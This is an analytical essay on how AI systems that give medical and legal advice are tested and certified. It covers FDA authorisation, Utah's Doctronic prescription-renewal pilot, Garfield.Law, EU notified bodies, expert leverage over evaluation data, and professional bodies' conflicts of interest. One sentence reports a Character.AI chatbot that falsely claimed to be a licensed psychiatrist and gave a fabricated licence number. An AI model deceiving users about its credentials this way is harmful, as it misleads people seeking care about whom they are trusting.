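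The average result from laboratories using the same method is a reasonable target for a blood glucose test, because glucose has a true value and the laboratories' mistakes are mostly unrelated. Advice on whether to start a drug often has no single correct answer, and averaging several AI models' answers would keep any error they share. The target for advice therefore has to come from experts or from what later happened to patients.

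### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies much diagnostic and treatment software as medical devices. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. To get authorisation, a company usually shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company normally supplies the test data and pays the experts who mark it, and the FDA reviews the results.

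The company can still have someone else do the marking. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The company's trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and a specialist reading centre at the University of Wisconsin supplied the correct answers. Among patients with usable results, IDx-DR detected 173 of 198 with more than mild disease (87%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (90%). The company had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

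This is close to what a credible certificate needs. The use is narrow, outsiders marked the images, and the targets were set before the results came in. But with only 198 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true rate could be below the target.

FDA scientists have also worked on test data that no seller would own. In one such project, Dudgeon and colleagues (2021) asked pathologists to estimate the density of immune cells in breast tumours. Nineteen pathologists made 1,645 evaluations of 64 slides, each with ten marked regions. Their estimates varied noticeably, and too many of the slides had few immune cells. The group planned larger studies and intended to seek feedback through an FDA programme that can accept a shared tool for use in many companies' applications. That would give competing products the same independent test, but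 the pilot was far from enough for approval.

The FDA can approve in advance a plan that sets out which updates a company may make and how it will test them. This deals with retesting better than any of the schemes below.

A lot of AI advice never goes through this process. US law exempts some software that gives doctors recommendations if the doctors can review the basis for those recommendations. Buyers will also soon have less information. From 28 December 2026, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools were built or how well they perform, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

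### Accreditation for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, works on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In September 2025 they published guidance that asks hospitals to set AI policies, monitor quality, check for bias and report safety problems voluntarily. They planned to follow it with more detailed playbooks and then a voluntary certification for hospitals.

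The scheme assesses how a hospital manages AI, so it doesn't involve an expert-marked test set. Two hospitals could both qualify while using products with very different error rates. A hospital that monitors its products properly should eventually notice a bad one, but only after using it on patients.

The American Medical Association holds that voluntary compliance is not sufficient and that medical specialty societies should set the standards for AI in their own fields, according to its policy as reprinted in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026). The association has not attached a test or a pass mark to that policy.

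### Utah's prescription trial

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs through an AI service from Doctronic. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price as $4. The system can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow such AI renewals, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled it would not intervene.

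Utah has not certified Doctronic's system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the published text of a contract signed in October 2025. The contract gives Doctronic temporary relief from certain rules, explicitly without endorsement or approval. The company may not mention the contract in advertising unless the state agrees.

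Doctronic supplied much of the initial evidence. Its application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations that both of the company's founders co-wrote. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. But deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. The state also consulted outside medical professionals before the launch and adopted many of their suggestions.

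The trial has three phases. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, physicians check renewals afterwards, though accounts differ on how many. Healthesystems says they review every decision, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample. In the third, the AI works mostly alone and physicians check random cases.

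According to Nonalgorithmic, the first phase covers 250 requests in each group of medicines and the second covers another 1,000. If physicians checked all 1,250 requests in a group and found no severe errors, the upper bound on that group's severe error rate would be 0.24%. That would be stronger evidence than most medical benchmarks can provide, and it would come from real patients.

The marking is weaker. In the first five months, physicians working for Doctronic agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The company also reports 97%, counting a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second approved it. Only disputed renewals went to a second physician, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it.

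The state later began its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. The number of renewals reviewed is missing, so the error rate can't be calculated. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Even as a share of all requests, the 13 cases would be about one in 180. A safety concern doesn't mean a patient was harmed, and Doctronic says there have been no adverse events.

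Physicians reviewing the AI's work may also miss information the AI lacks. Patients on the thyroid drug levothyroxine need blood tests, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results. In a May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state examined whether to require access to patients' health records. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argues that prescription renewals often require individual judgement and are not low-risk paperwork, which would make the task less narrow than it looks.

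Utah's doctors had little say at the start. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it and called for immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), arguing that a physician was still checking every renewal and noting that the board's role is advisory. But it invited the board to review the data, and the two sides later set up a working group.

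The programme has since grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names pilots by three more companies and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots extend to acne care and postpartum physical therapy, and that the state has brought in outside evaluators. Their results would be better evidence than Doctronic's own figures, especially if the evaluators choose which cases to check.

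On 24 November, Utah published a draft law that would keep systems like this inside the trial programme. Review would count as meaningful only if a clinician assessed each output before it reached the patient. Checking a sample would not count, so the third phase of Doctronic's trial could not become ordinary practice. Whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review could also face malpractice claims as a health care provider. The draft has no bill number yet and may change.

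Malpractice claims give a company a reason to be careful, but they come after the harm. They could also make reliable error rates more valuable to doctors. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. If an AI system had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient. The share was 48.8% when participants were also told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

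### An AI law firm in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that delivers its services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

The regulator looked at how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and deal with false statements by the AI. The system can't suggest case law, which removes one common source of invented citations. Clients approve each step. Named solicitors remain responsible, much as an engineer does after sealing a set of plans. The regulator can discipline them or withdraw the firm's authorisation.

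The announcement gave no error rate and mentioned no expert-marked test set, so a client who knows whom to blame for a bad claim letter still can't tell how often the system writes one. Debt claims would suit a test of this because the amounts and deadlines can mostly be checked, and solicitors could mark several hundred past claims that the firm had not chosen.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

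In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies check many medical devices before sale. National authorities appoint these bodies, and manufacturers pay them. EU device rules require this check for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for such products on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The manufacturer still supplies the test results, but a notified body that isn't satisfied with them can run its own tests. This power is useful, but few notified bodies are likely to have hundreds of secret, expert-marked cases ready for each type of product. Professional societies could supply the cases.

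*Healthy AI*, the law firm Sheppard's review of 2025, gives August 2026 as the general start date for the rules on high-risk systems, with some deadlines in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules, to as late as August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Outside medicine, notified bodies have a much smaller role. The Act treats systems that rate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but their makers assess the systems themselves. A chatbot that advises tenants on eviction generally isn't classed as high-risk.

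### Where certification reaches furthest

| Route | What the authority decides | Who supplies the expert marks |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratory testing | Whether a laboratory may keep doing a test | Approved programmes set the targets |
| FDA authorisation of IDx-DR | Whether the company may sell the device | An outside reading centre, in the company's trial |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Whether a hospital manages AI properly | Nobody |
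| Utah's trial | Whether a company may operate under a waiver | The company's physicians, then volunteers for the state |
| Garfield.Law | Whether a firm may practise law | Nobody, as far as the regulator has announced |
| EU notified bodies | Whether a manufacturer may sell a device | Usually the manufacturer |

Certification seems to be most extensive where the task is narrow, experts agree on the answer and someone other than the seller holds the test data. Laboratory testing meets all three conditions. IDx-DR met the first two and had outside graders. A general chatbot can discuss a patient's symptoms without any certificate, and authorities mostly intervene afterwards. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* reports that Pennsylvania took action against Character.AI after a chatbot falsely claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fabricated licence number.

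Prof. Valmed, a German product that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions, obtained European certification in 2025 in the second-highest risk class for devices. Doctors can ask it open-ended questions, so certification doesn't strictly require a narrow task. It helps that a doctor reads each answer before acting on it, but Baker Donelson notes that clinicians often fail to catch AI errors, so the certificate may depend on a safeguard that is weaker than it appears.

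*AusClinBench* covers a narrow set of published rules, and its author doesn't sell the models it tests, but no authority uses it to approve anything. Banks can validate their models against real outcomes, and supervisors can inspect that validation, but it produces no certificate that another bank could use. Good test data is of limited use for certification until an authority decides to rely on it.

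Utah and Garfield.Law show that authorities will also let AI systems work before independent test data exists. Both chose fairly narrow tasks and kept a person or company answerable for mistakes. That may be a sensible way to begin, particularly if independent markers grade the early cases, but a patient or client can infer little about a system's error rate from its permission to operate.

The cost of testing explains much of the pattern. Certifying one narrow use to a limit of one severe error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test cases without a severe error. A legal chatbot covering 50 areas of law would need 150,000 cases to meet the same limit in each, and marking them would cost $22.5 million at the illustrative rates. A regulator could instead certify it for one area at a time, perhaps starting with eviction notices in a single state, and require it to refer all other questions to a lawyer.

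## Can experts use control of test data to hold developers to account?

Most AI products that give professional advice don't need a certificate, so a regulator or professional body can't stop their sale by refusing one. The computer scientist Nick Vincent thinks experts could still put pressure on developers, because developers depend on them to find out how well the products work. He calls this bargaining power "evaluation data leverage" in a March 2025 blog post of the same name (Vincent, 2025).

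### Vincent's argument

The post followed OpenAI's release of Deep Research, an AI agent that searches for sources and writes a long report. Vincent's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI products now turn out work that would take a person hours, and judging it takes an expert hours too. OpenAI's own three examples were supposed to have saved four, five and two hours.
2. Developers want their products to work in every field, so they need experts from every field. A few people can test a vacuum cleaner thoroughly, but nobody can judge research in both tax law and cardiology.
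3. Experts who write reports for comparison must do so without AI, or the comparison means little. Vincent suspects that someone will have to watch them work, by webcam or screen recording.
4. Experts in a field can organise and refuse, which he thinks could make it "functionally impossible" to measure AI's performance there.
5. Developers want the measurement, so they would have to bargain for it.

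To show how much labour this could take, Vincent uses the English Wikipedia, with almost 7 million articles, as a rough map of human knowledge. Commissioning an expert report on a tenth of those topics would cost

700,000 reports × 5 hours × $200 an hour = $700 million

Two experts per report would double the bill to $1.4 billion, and he suggests that measuring inter-rater agreement properly might take tens of billions.

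That price covers every topic. A developer that only wanted to know how often its product produced an acceptable report could test a random 1,000 of those topics for $1 million and get an answer accurate to within about 3 percentage points. The cost rises if buyers want a reliable figure for each subject. Even then, $10 billion would pay for about 14 experts per report, while NOHARM, the Stanford and Harvard test of harmful medical advice, used three per item.

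A later estimate in *Attestation across the AI Supply Chain* (Vincent, 2026) is more realistic. It assumes 30 medical specialties with 1,000 cases each, and ten physicians who each spend half an hour on every case. That comes to 150,000 hours, or $30 million at the same rate, for one version of one model. Writing the cases and settling disagreements would cost extra.

The industry can afford the $30 million that Vincent's medical test would cost. According to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, the data firm Mercor was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day in November 2025, which would add up to $30 million in about 20 days. High costs may stop a medical society from running such a test, but they give experts little power over a large developer. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether experts can refuse.

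Vincent expects professionals in medicine and law to be best placed, because organisations already represent them. He is less hopeful about ordinary office work, where few employees bargain collectively and the employer usually owns what they produce. A large firm could record its staff at work and turn the recordings into a test without asking them.

He also points out that nothing in a document marks it as test data. Experts can therefore withhold test data selectively only if they know what a client will do with their work. Their leverage also "waxes and wanes", and he thinks it is greatest just after a new kind of product appears, before anyone has measured it.

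Vincent narrowed the claim in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (Vincent, 2026). People can put pressure on a company, he explains, by withholding data (a "data strike") or by giving it to a competitor. He concedes that strikes over training data have become harder, because one person's contribution matters less as training sets grow, but he sees more promise in scarce test data, especially in small fields where a reader of the guide might be one of only ten real experts. He writes that AI companies will look for substitutes such as licensed or synthetic data, but that this shifts leverage to the people who can supply whatever data remains scarce.

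The *Attestation* essay proposes verifiable records of who tested a model, how many answers they reviewed and what process they used, in the hope that buyers, insurers and regulators will ask for them. But it also notes that buyers may not care, and that making experts' work visible does not by itself give them bargaining power. Experts would also need contracts, unions or laws to enforce their terms.

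### Can experts withhold their marking?

In a profession with a million members, roughly the number of doctors in the United States, 10,000 would still be willing to mark AI answers if 99% refused. That is 38 times the 262 physicians OpenAI needed for HealthBench, so more than 99.97% would have to refuse to leave OpenAI without enough. Those 10,000 could complete all 150,000 hours of Vincent's medical test by working 15 hours each.

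No profession has ever held a boycott that complete, and OpenAI recruited physicians who had practised in 60 countries, so a strike in one country would not be enough. Refusals could still make a test worse, because the doctors who agreed to mark might be less experienced or come mostly from a few specialties. But a hospital that sees only the score could not tell that the test had got worse.

In Vincent's small fields, by contrast, experts can stop a test by refusing to take part. If ten people can judge a treatment for a rare disease and a test needs three of them, eight refusals are enough. But the developer may not need the test. In Mercor's map of US work, the benchmarks counted covered only 924 of 18,797 job tasks. The list of benchmarks was short, but the true coverage is probably still low, and developers still sell general-purpose models to people who do the other tasks. A chatbot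 with no score for a rare disease will usually still answer questions about it.

US competition law is another obstacle, because most expert markers are independent contractors, and the law can bar contractors from jointly refusing work to get higher fees. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients at public expense stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within weeks. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott had been illegal price-fixing, because the lawyers were independent businesses and not employees.

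A boycott over safety would be easier to defend than one over pay, but the safety motive might not be enough to make it legal. In 1978 the same court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A professional body takes less legal risk if it publishes a standard, declines to endorse products that fall short, and leaves members free to work for whomever they like.

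### What developers can't easily replace

| What experts or their institutions can withhold | Who decides | What a developer can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of marking | Each expert | Hire someone else |
| A profession's endorsement | Its professional body | Sell without it, or cite a university's test |
| Confidential records | Hospitals, law firms, banks | Pay experts to invent realistic cases |
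| Exam questions still in use | Exam boards | Use published practice questions |

Only a college of surgeons can grant its endorsement, so a developer can't buy it from anyone else. But the endorsement gives the college power only if customers want it. AMBOSS and Doximity advertised a Stanford and Harvard ranking, which suggests that makers of clinical tools value a respected name, but so far they have been able to get one without a professional body's help.

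Confidential records are useful and hard to replace, but experts hired one at a time can't lawfully share them. In its job advertisement *Contract Lawyer*, Mercor asks lawyers to create realistic contracts, correct them and write the criteria for judging an AI system's review, and promises that the work will not involve confidential information from any employer or client. Still, according to Slashdot's summary, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, acknowledged in 2025 that trade secrets could be compromised given how much work people submit.

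An invented contract can be a good test, but it contains only the problems its author thought of. A law firm's files also contain problems nobody expected. The firm, not the bar association, controls those files, subject to its duties to clients. A hospital with years of consultation records has leverage over a developer that wants them, but it may prefer to use that leverage to get money or a discount on the product, whatever its doctors think about safety.

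Exam boards control their test data most tightly but may have the least leverage. Developers can't get the live questions, but current models do so well on practice questions that another exam score would add little to the developers' advertising. The boards may get more leverage from their experience of writing fresh questions every year. *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* argues that a supplier loses leverage once a developer has trained on a fixed dataset, but keeps it if the data needs constant renewal. Test questions also become less useful as they leak, so a body that can keep replacing them has more to bargain with than one that sells its archive.

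### The market for individual experts

Professional bodies also have to compete with the offers their members get from data firms. Mercor, which investors have valued at $10 billion, supplies tens of thousands of part-time specialists to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

Advertised pay varies widely. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reports much lower maximum rates for some other specialists, while Surge AI offers start-up chief executives and venture capitalists up to $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's summary. These top rates are a poor guide to what most people earn over a month. Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of workers for *The Verge*, and Longreads summarises the work he found as low-paying and precarious.

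Many of these workers can't easily refuse a project. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes people facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find jobs, alongside professionals earning extra money in the evenings. A cardiologist with a full clinic can turn down a project that seems unsafe, but an unemployed lawyer with rent to pay probably can't. The data firm needs only one expert to accept.

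The contracts weaken the experts' position further. According to Mercor's support page, contractors sign a confidentiality and inventions assignment agreement, and the documents include clauses on intellectual property, non-competition and exclusivity. Contractors can read everything before signing and decline, but Mercor will not change a clause for an individual because, it says, a standard agreement is fairer to everyone. Older worker terms in Mercor's *Terms of service* also barred people, for two years after they left, from working for any client Mercor had introduced them to.

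Suppose a pharmacist on such a contract writes 40 rubrics on drug interactions and notices that the client's chatbot keeps missing a fatal interaction. She normally doesn't own the rubrics, so she can't give them to a pharmacists' society or take them back if the client misuses them. Describing the chatbot's mistakes publicly could breach her duty of confidentiality. She may not know whose chatbot it is, which makes it hard to boycott the company.

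Workers have started to push back, mostly through the courts and mostly over pay, status and privacy:

- Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had wrongly treated workers as independent contractors, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. The company denied liability. King & Siegel is a law firm that invites workers with similar complaints to get in touch.
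- A similar suit against Mercor began in Texas in May 2026. A month later the company asked the judge to send the dispute to private arbitration, as Morse (2026), in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*, reports.
- After Mercor's data breach, contractors alleged that it had exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers, according to Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. Another suit, filed in California on 21 April, accuses Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and passing that data to clients, according to Law in Action.

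Unions are also involved. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA (a union of Google workers) and the campaign group TechEquity, collects US data workers' complaints about low wages, unpaid training and unclear performance measures. These workers can have little bargaining power. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor ended thousands of contracts in late 2025 and restarted the work at much lower rates. A firm would find it harder to do that to scarce specialists.

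These disputes could matter for Vincent's argument, even though none is about how well an AI system performs or whether it is safe to sell. Employees in the United States have a legal right to form a union and strike that independent contractors lack. If data workers won recognition as employees under labour law, they could refuse work together with much less fear of a competition case.

### How a test result can bind a developer

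Experts can have influence by stopping a test, but also by running one and relying on somebody else to act on the result, such as a buyer, an insurer, a professional worried about discipline, a court or a regulator.

A buyer can make a test a condition of the contract, and the US government has gone furthest in putting this into written policy. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued companion memos on how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22).

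Software that recommends treatments at a federal hospital would probably count as "high-impact" AI, the category that replaced the earlier labels for systems affecting people's rights or safety. Under M-25-21, as Ho and colleagues describe it, the hospital's agency must test the software in realistic conditions before using it. The agency must also write an assessment of the software's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data, and have someone independent within the agency review it. After launch, staff must keep checking whether the software's performance has changed.

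M-25-22 protects the agency's ability to do all this, because the contract can't rule out tests that the other memo requires. It also calls for plans that define measurable outcomes and for officials to monitor performance more actively. An agency could therefore set a limit in the contract on how many severe errors the software may make on 1,000 cases, and refuse to renew if it makes more.

Neither memo guarantees doctors a role. The reviewer has to be independent but doesn't have to be a physician, and the agency can choose its own questions and pass mark. Under M-25-21, an agency that can't see a vendor's model or data can put questions to the product and observe the answers, or it can give the vendor test data and receive the results, which would reveal the questions to the vendor. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and a later administration can rewrite the memos, as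 this one did with its predecessor's.

The memos bind only federal agencies, but vendors that want government customers have to be ready for testing, so private hospitals may find it easier to ask for the same terms. A group of hospitals could also agree on a common test and require a result before any of them signs a contract, though they would first need advice on competition law.

Vincent names insurers among the parties that could demand evidence about AI systems, and sees some early movement from firms such as the insurance broker Marsh. A good precedent comes from the 1890s, when American fire insurers paid for tests of electrical equipment. The laboratory they supported became UL, whose mark is still on many appliances.

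In an invented example, a group of clinics gets 10,000 pieces of advice a year from an AI system. If one in 200 contains a severe error that reaches a patient, there will be about 50 such errors a year. If one in 50 of those errors leads to a $200,000 payout, the clinics' insurer can expect to pay $200,000 a year. With a system whose error rate is one in 1,000, it could expect to pay $40,000. The insurer could therefore offer a large discount for the safer system, which would give clinics a reason to ask vendors for a trustworthy error rate.

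Insurers have little claims history for AI advice so far. They can also protect themselves more cheaply by excluding AI from a policy, which puts pressure on the clinic but does not show which product is safer.

A published error rate makes a lawyer's duty to understand AI tools more specific. After the Stanford study of Westlaw's AI tool, for example, a lawyer who relied on the tool without checking its answers could hardly claim to have had no warning of its errors. But any sanctions fall on the lawyer, and they affect the developer only if enough lawyers cancel their subscriptions.

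Test results can also become evidence in court. If they showed that a company knew its product kept missing drug interactions and sold it unchanged, an injured patient would have a stronger case. This gives developers a reason to fix the faults they know about, but also a reason to avoid looking for faults or to keep the results private.

New EU rules on product liability try to deal with the second problem. They are due to cover software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court will be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results. If the company refuses, the court will be able to presume that the product was defective. The rules cover injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, so they could help a patient harmed by a chatbot's advice about a drug but not a saver who lost a pension.

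Control of test data has the strongest effect when a regulator will not let a product or service operate without a particular test result. US medical laboratories face this requirement in proficiency testing. If AI vendors faced it too, whoever ran the approved test would have real power over them, because vendors couldn't get the legally required result by hiring other experts.

### Has it worked?

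Expert test results have changed an AI product, a company's claims or a rule in only a few cases. The clearest case involves an older AI model sold by Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software. The model warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published a test of the model by Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who used their own hospital's records. The model had missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

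Epic disputed the analysis, but the following year it overhauled the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Journalists had also been investigating the product, so the study may not have been the only reason for the changes. The researchers could check the model without a demonstration account from Epic because they worked at a hospital that already used it and held the necessary records.

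In law, the Stanford study seems to have led Thomson Reuters to reveal more about its AI research tool, including an internal error rate. It is harder to tell whether the study changed the product, since the company was updating it anyway.

Utah's medical licensing board had no test results of its own when it called for Doctronic's prescription service to be suspended. It got a working group and a chance to review the data instead.

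All three cases involved publishing a result or an objection. No profession appears to have got an AI product changed by withholding its members' grading. Vendors have had more success withholding results. LexisNexis, for example, pulled its scores from the first Vals AI report.

### How developers can respond

If an expert refuses to take part, the developer's easiest response is to hire someone else. Judging by the numbers above, this will nearly always work for general medicine or common legal questions. A developer can also reduce the number of experts it needs. Grader models already do much of the marking, and AI-written criteria are now nearly as good as human ones on a test of general questions, though not on safety.

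Outcome data, such as loan defaults and confirmed diagnoses, could make expert opinion even less important. If patients did better with an AI system in a fair trial, an expert panel's low marks for its advice would be a poor reason to reject it. But developers usually have to get this data from hospitals and banks, so they come to depend on those institutions instead of individual experts.

A fairer objection from developers is that doctors and lawyers sell services that compete with AI, so they could set an unreasonably high pass mark to protect their incomes and justify it on safety grounds. To be credible, a professional body would have to show that its own members could pass the test, or at least publish their results.

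Finally, a company can refuse to give testers access. That is difficult for the maker of a public chatbot, because a tester can open an ordinary account, but much easier for a vendor that sells only to institutions under contract. A medical society can't force such a vendor to take its test, but a hospital can decline to buy until the vendor does. The society might get further by persuading ten large hospital groups to ask for its test than by persuading 100,000 doctors to stop marking for AI companies.

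## Should professional bodies hold the tests, or someone else?

If ten hospital groups agreed to demand the same test, someone would still have to write it, keep it secure and run it. Medical colleges and bar associations are obvious candidates because they already define competent practice. But their members sell the kind of advice that AI systems now offer for much less.

### What professional bodies can offer

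A committee of heart specialists can tell which omissions from a chatbot's answer would put a patient in hospital and which are minor. It also knows when practice changes, often because it wrote the new guideline. A data firm that once hired three cardiologists to write an answer key may not notice when the key goes out of date.

Professional bodies can also get experts to help without paying market rates. Guha and colleagues suggest that bar associations could give lawyers continuing education credit for helping with tests. If 600 lawyers gave four hours each, an association would have 2,400 hours of marking, enough for the roughly 3,000 cases needed to certify one narrow use.

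A professional body that licenses its members can punish them. A state board can suspend a doctor who relies carelessly on an AI product, though it has no such power over the product's maker. It could also discipline a marker who sold test questions, whereas a data firm could only sue.

In malpractice cases, judges and juries also often treat a professional body's guidelines as evidence of what a competent practitioner would have done. If a college of surgeons announced that a product had failed its test, a hospital that bought it anyway would find that decision harder to defend in court.

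The College of American Pathologists shows that a professional society can run tests with real consequences. Many of its members work in the laboratories it tests, so it might be tempted to grade them leniently. Federal rules on grading and penalties limit how lenient it can be.

### Whose interests do they protect?

Professional bodies would be tempted to mark AI too harshly. Much of the economic research on how professions use their control over who may practise is unflattering to them. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing raised prices in 9 of 11 studies and improved quality in only 2 of 12 studies.

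In a case close to the argument about AI, some US states let nurse practitioners work with less supervision by doctors. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that stricter supervision rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16%, with no visible effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Those are crude measures of quality, since few routine check-ups end in a death or a lawsuit.

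Licensing has sometimes saved lives. Anderson and colleagues found that maternal deaths fell by 6 to 7% where US states and cities began licensing midwives in the early twentieth century. Professional standards probably help most where bad practice is dangerous and customers can't recognise it, as with some AI advice.

The US Supreme Court considered a professional board's self-interest in 2015. Dentists in North Carolina had complained to the state dental board about salons and mall kiosks that whitened teeth. Most complaints were about low prices, and few mentioned harm. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, and one represented consumers. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the businesses and their suppliers to stop, and the businesses left the market.

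The Court ruled that being a state agency did not by itself exempt the board from competition law. A board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto them, and not work in the same market.

A medical board run by practising doctors would face the same requirement if it set an AI test and ordered services to close if they failed it. Under the ruling, doctors could still write the questions and mark the answers, but someone outside the profession would need the final say over a ban.

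Private associations don't even have that route to an exemption. The American Medical Association (AMA) lost a competition case in 1987 over its efforts to stop doctors from working with chiropractors. The judge accepted that the association was genuinely worried about unscientific treatment, but found that it had not shown that a less restrictive method would fail. Publishing test results is less restrictive, because patients and doctors can still choose a product that did badly.

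Bar associations have had similar disputes over software. The North Carolina State Bar and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, argued for years over whether the company was practising law without a licence. They settled in 2015, a few months after the dental ruling. LegalZoom agreed to have a lawyer review its blank templates and to tell customers that its documents don't replace a lawyer's advice. The lawyer checks each template once instead of reading every customer's document, much as a certifier would approve one version of an AI system.

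Patients and clients may also want different things from a test than professionals do. A lawyer may compare a chatbot's advice on eviction with an hour of her own, while a tenant who can't afford that hour will compare it with a web search. If only lawyers set the pass mark, they could reject a system that would leave many tenants better off, and putting one consumer on a board of eight is unlikely to prevent this.

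Few professional bodies have the engineers and statisticians to run such a test, and a partner that sells AI products would have its own conflict of interest.

### What the American Medical Association wants

The AMA's policies demand evidence and set limits that protect doctors' role. The association can't grant or suspend a medical licence, but it has wide influence. It says in a press release that it convenes more than 190 state and specialty medical societies.

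Its delegates adopted a series of AI policies in June 2026, which Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, sets out. In October the AMA added a framework for AI agents. They must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. Industry groups have been writing such guidance because there is no federal regulation of these agents, as Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, points out. At the end of October the AMA also set out how different parties should share responsibility when clinical AI fails, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

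The AMA's position on licences for AI hardened during the year. A resolution submitted in March (AMA, 2026) proposed model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care, and to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI. In June the delegates asked for a study of how states might regulate and license AI that performs clinical work. In November the AMA published an account of a new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

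| AMA policy | Could good test results satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| AI that acts with some autonomy needs auditable data showing that it is safe and effective | Yes |
| Insurers' AI tools for clinical review need an audit every year and after any material change | Yes |
| AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence | Yes, up to the limits below |
| AI that acts with some autonomy must work at the direction of the treating physician | No |
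| AI must not replace a physician's review in decisions about insurance coverage | No |
| AI can't be licensed as a physician | No |

The audit policy is the most precise of the demands for evidence. A change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines would trigger a new audit, so an insurer couldn't rely on a result for an old version. But the policy covers only the tools insurers use to decide whether to pay for care. For the tools doctors use, the AMA promises to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evidence and validation.

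Doctors therefore want the strictest audit schedule for software that can deny them payment. Patients also have a stake, since a wrong denial can leave them without treatment. But an update to a doctor's own AI tool can also harm patients, and the case for auditing that tool every year is just as good.

The AMA gives several reasons for caution. Its science council reports that AI systems can reason opaquely and make things up, and that nobody yet knows their full effect on patients' health. Insurers' tools may also rely on data that lags behind current guidelines. Better evidence could settle most of these concerns, so they support testing but not a permanent limit.

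*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, published by the AMA in August 2026, makes the argument for permanent limits. It says that physicians weigh competing risks, fit decisions to each patient's wishes and take responsibility for the outcome, and that patients trust them because of a human relationship. It accepts that doctors need not keep every task they perform today.

Researchers could test some of this by comparing how well doctors and AI systems weigh risks, or by asking patients whom they trust. Testing can't settle who is responsible, because a low error rate doesn't determine whom an injured patient can sue. But a law could make the AI company liable, as Utah's draft law might. A patient may want a human relationship when discussing cancer but not when renewing a blood-pressure prescription.

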